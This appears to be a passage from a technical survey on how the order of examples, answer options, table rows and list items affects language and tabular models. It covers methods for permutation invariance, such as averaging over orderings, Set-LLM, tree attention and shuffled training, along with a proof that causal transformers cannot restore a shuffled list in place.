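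The order of worked examples in a prompt has a smaller effect. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models ten sets of examples in ten orders each and scored them on 500 test questions. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the same examples were reordered and 2.3 points when they were replaced. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered more than the choice of examples. On classification tasks, using separate questions to choose the best of 128 random orders gave about 99% of the best achievable accuracy. But the best order for one mathematics test was no better than a random order on another.

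For retrieved documents, *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of the relevant documents with several models and found that performance differed substantially. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) reports that shuffling the same evidence lowered accuracy from 0.534 to 0.487, but its system arranges evidence in a learned order, so the shuffle may have destroyed useful information.

Both the rows and the columns of a table can be reordered, so an 8-by-8 table has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, layouts, as *The Power of Order* (2026) notes. Finding the worst one therefore takes a search. Tests of this kind also need questions whose answers don't depend on order. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) keeps the header fixed and leaves out questions about the first or last row. An answer option such as "both A and B" has the same problem, because its meaning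 changes when the other options move.

### Averaging over all orderings

You can make any model invariant by running it on every ordering of the items and averaging its probabilities. Suppose a model must name the capital of France from three options. It gives Paris a weight of 3, Lyon 2 and Nice 1, doubles the weight of whichever option comes first, and divides by the total. Each of the first three rows below covers two orderings.

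```
first option     Paris     Lyon     Nice     answer
Paris            66.7%    22.2%    11.1%     Paris
Lyon             37.5%    50.0%    12.5%     Lyon
Nice             42.9%    28.6%    28.6%     Paris
average          49.0%    33.6%    17.4%     Paris
```

With three items, each answer depends on their order, but the average over all six orderings does not, because every starting order leads to the same six. Averaging over every ordering takes n! runs for n items, which is 24 for four items and more than 3.6 million for ten.

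Averaging over only some of the orderings takes less compute but no longer guarantees the same result for every input order. The three rotations of "Paris, Lyon, Nice" are all different from the three rotations of "Paris, Nice, Lyon", so the two averages can differ. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, a model trained by Liu and colleagues scored 17.1 points lower in the worst case than on average. Averaging over all rotations reduced the gap to 8.7 points, and averaging over eight random orders reduced it to 7.8.

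Ok and colleagues examined a method that runs the model twice, once with the options in a given order and once with them reversed. It multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. With four options, reversal exchanges A with D and B with C. A preference that grows steadily from A to D therefore cancels, while a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. The method removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions that a model got wrong in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, so some of the added stability came from models settling on a wrong answer.

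### Networks with invariance built in

The Set Transformer (Lee et al., 2019) uses attention with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings. To save computation on large sets, it can have a fixed number of learned vectors attend to the items, then have the items attend to the resulting summaries. The first step is invariant, like the learned-query readout described earlier, and the second is equivariant. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (Hassan, Loka et al., 2025) uses this two-step attention with 128 learned vectors. For 1,024 items, this takes about 262,000 attention scores per head (2 × 128 × 1,024) instead of about a million.

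A prompt is harder to handle, because it mixes ordered text with unordered lists. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, convert an ordinary language model in four steps:

1. Remove the positional encodings.
2. Remove the causal mask from the prompt. Without this step, the mask would still reveal the order.
3. Number the tokens again, but start every option at the same position. If the question ends at position 6, each option begins at position 7.
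4. Stop tokens in different options from attending to one another.

The last step is necessary because shared positions alone don't show which words belong to the same item. "Paris is great" and "London is awful" contain the same word-position pairs as "Paris is awful" and "London is great". When "great" can attend only to words in its own item, its vector depends on which city it describes.

When two whole options swap places, their position numbers and their part of the mask move with them, so the equivariance proof still holds. Egressy and Stühmer trained each intermediate version of a small model, Gemma 2B, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing gets about 25% right. The worst-case score again counts only questions that the model answers correctly in every order.

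```
version of the model                          average     worst case
causal mask and ordinary positions             55.2%        23.7%
causal mask, no positions                      35.7%        14.8%
no causal mask, no positions                   32.1%        32.1%
options start at the same position             51.3%        51.3%
same, and options cannot attend to others      57.8%        57.8%
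```

The third version ignores all word order and is only a little better than guessing. The last version is as good in its worst case as on average, and slightly better than the original model. Across five base models and four tests, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons. It also beat a majority vote over the orderings in 16 of 20, although the vote needs up to k! runs for k options. Egressy and Stühmer had to evaluate in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding differences could otherwise make the answers depend on order.

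Tree attention, which Liu and colleagues favour, is similar but keeps the causal mask within each option. Each token in an option attends to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, and all options start at the same position. A final token attends to everything and is used to compare the options.

### Training on shuffled lists

Training can also teach a model to ignore order, by presenting the same kind of question with its options in random order. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested this on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores one marker token per option. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 questions and measured flips on 951 others:

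```
version of Laya                              flip rate     mean accuracy
released                                       25.8%           69.1%
fine-tuned, options in a fixed order           11.4%           86.6%
fine-tuned, options shuffled                    7.2%           86.3%
fine-tuned, options in parallel                 0.5%           86.0%
```

Most of the improvement came from the additional training, which also made the model more accurate. Shuffling accounted for only 4.2 points. In the parallel layout, the options share positions and cannot attend to one another, as in tree attention. The remaining 0.5% is probably due to rounding. A language model wrote and checked all the questions, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model.

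Liu and colleagues compared built-in, averaged and learned invariance on one model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows averages over seven tests. The loss is the gap, in points, between average and worst-case accuracy.

```
method                                         average accuracy     loss
ordinary training                                    67.9            10.4
four passes over the data, same order                67.1            14.2
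four passes over the data, new order each time       67.7             9.5
average of the answers to eight random orders        68.7             3.5
each option encoded without the question             60.5             0
tree attention, added after training                 66.8             0
tree attention, used during training                 67.9             0
```

Shuffling helped compared with the same amount of training in a fixed order, but repeating the data made the model more order-sensitive, which cancelled most of the gain. Encoding each option on its own removes the sensitivity but has a serious drawback, because an option's encoding cannot depend on the question. On questions with a negation, such as "which of these is not...", the model that encodes options separately scored 44.4%, against 68.0% for the ordinary one.

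Tree attention achieved exact invariance in one pass without lowering average accuracy. It answered about as many questions per second as the ordinary model, but each training step took about 20% longer. The comparison covers one base model and one training recipe, so the size of each effect may differ with other models or recipes.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass, without further training. Its predictions should not depend on the order of the rows or columns, or on how the classes are numbered. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three families of these models on 49 classification datasets.

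All of these models can ignore row order. TabPFNv2 also gives each row a signature, but turning it off does not reduce accuracy. Only Mitra ignores column order by construction, because it has no positional encoding and treats every column the same way. In the released models, reordering the columns could change accuracy by up to 8 points on a dataset. None of the models ignores class order, but running a model once per class, to separate that class from all the others, makes its predictions independent of that order.

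Biloš and colleagues then removed the positional components from the trained models. Accuracy did not change when they set TabPFNv2's column-specific weights to zero or removed TabICLv2's rotary encoding, but neither model became fully invariant to column order. TabPFNv2 processes columns in pairs and became invariant only to swaps within a pair and to the order of the pairs, while TabICLv2 became invariant only to circular shifts of the columns. The older TabICLv1 does become fully invariant to column order without its rotary encoding, but loses about 15 points of accuracy. Retraining it from scratch without the encoding reduced the loss to 0.8 points, and also making it invariant to class order raised the loss to 2.6 points.

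The positional devices protect against what Biloš and colleagues call representation collapse. One of their test datasets describes a balance scale in four columns: the weight and its distance from the centre on the left, then the same on the right. Each column contains the values 1 to 5 equally often, so its values don't show which column it is. The row 5, 5, 1, 1 tips left and the row 1, 1, 5, 5 tips right. A network that ignores the order of the numbers when it compresses a row into a vector gives both rows the same vector.

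In the simplest version, a row has three binary columns and the label is the value in the first column. This is the "starts with a" task for strings of length 3. A network that ignores order can label at most 6 of the 8 possible rows correctly (75%).

Mitra avoids the collapse and scores 96% on the balance data, even though it is column-invariant. Column invariance only requires the same answer when the columns of the whole table are reordered, not when the entries of a single row are. For example, if the labelled rows are 1, 0 → A and 0, 1 → B, the new row 1, 0 should be labelled A. Swapping the two columns everywhere turns the new row into 0, 1 and the labelled rows into 0, 1 → A and 1, 0 → B, so the answer is still A. A network can find it by comparing each entry with the others in its column, without knowing which column comes first. Biloš and colleagues suggest that Mitra succeeds because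 it brings in the labels early and does not compress rows.

TabICLv2 compresses rows, but it distinguishes columns in two ways, with the rotary encoding and by grouping neighbouring columns. On a synthetic dataset with 12 columns, removing both lowered its accuracy by 50 points, to that of always guessing the most common class. Removing only the rotary encoding had almost no effect. So both can look unnecessary on ordinary datasets, partly because each can replace the other.

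### Probabilistic models

Hassan and colleagues studied transformers that predict a probability distribution from a set of observations, for example over the value of an unknown curve at a new point. The observations have no order, and these models process them with unmasked attention. They also trained a plain causal transformer that reads the observations as a sequence, and it did substantially worse at predicting random curves for every number of observations they tried. The comparison changed the whole design, so it does not isolate the effect of invariance. But a causal mask does have a clear disadvantage here, because it prevents the vectors of early observations from taking later ones into account.

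Full invariance takes a lot of computation when predictions depend on one another. Each new prediction joins the set, and because attention is unmasked, the network must then recompute the vectors of all observations. Hassan and colleagues process the observations once, as an unordered set, and add the predictions in a causal sequence that attends to the set. With 128 observations and 16 predictions, this reduces the number of attention scores from roughly 330,000 to 19,000.

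On random curves, the shortcut performed almost as well as full recomputation, with an average log-likelihood (higher is better) of 2.51 compared with 2.57. Independent predictions scored 2.22. The shortcut makes the result depend on the order of the predictions, so the joint probability is averaged over 128 random orders. Removing the positional vectors from the causal part left the score at 2.51, presumably because the mask already supplies the order.

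### Restoring a shuffled list

Putting the items into a standard order, such as alphabetical order, before they enter the model also gives invariance. A model might learn to do this internally, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a causal transformer cannot do so in place, even if the input includes each item's correct position.

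Suppose the original list is a, b, c and the shuffled list is c, a, b. The input has six rows. The first three give the original places of the shuffled items, and the last three hold the items:

```
row                1    2    3    4    5    6
input              3    1    2    c    a    b
restored list                     a    b    c
```

Row 4 of the output must contain a, but a first appears in row 5 of the input. Under a causal mask, output row 4 does not depend on input row 5, however many layers the network has. If another letter replaces a, the required entry in row 4 changes but the network's output there does not, so the network is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. Starting the list in an earlier row doesn't help, because that row depends on even less of the input. Starting it later is impossible, because the three entries need three consecutive rows and the input ends at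 row 6.

The same argument applies to every shuffle that moves anything. The items' positions have the same sum before and after the shuffle, so if one item has moved earlier, another has moved later. The item that moved later must return to an earlier row, which the mask prevents.

The theorem concerns a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, with one head per layer. Each layer appends its output to the token's vector instead of adding it. Positions are one-hot vectors, in which a single 1 marks the row. The proof relies only on the mask, so adding feed-forward blocks or more heads, or using a different positional encoding, would not remove the obstacle.

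Without the mask, two attention layers are enough. In the first layer, each item copies its original place from the matching row, so c receives 3, a receives 1 and b receives 2. In the second, rows 1, 2 and 3 each attend to the item labelled with their own number, so they then contain a, b and c in that order.

Adding three blank tokens at the end of the input also solves the problem, even with the mask. The first layer works as before, and in the second, each blank attends to the item with its own number. All the items come before the blanks, so the mask doesn't block this attention. Alur and colleagues conjecture that the extra tokens in a chain of thought help partly by providing this kind of space, whatever the tokens contain.

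They also trained a two-layer version on lists of ten items, each a random string of ten bits. With the mask, the squared error was about 2.5 per item, the same as guessing one half for every bit. Without the mask, it fell to 0.00015. The theorem alone does not explain an error as high as 2.5, because in a random shuffle of ten items, an average of 55% land at or before their original position, and a masked network could in principle restore those.

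A language model normally writes its answer after the list, at a position that can attend to every item. A model can also be invariant without restoring the order. For example, in a single causal layer without positional encodings, the last output does not depend on the order of the earlier tokens. The theorem therefore rules out one way to achieve invariance inside the model, but it does not imply that a causal model must be sensitive to the order of its options.
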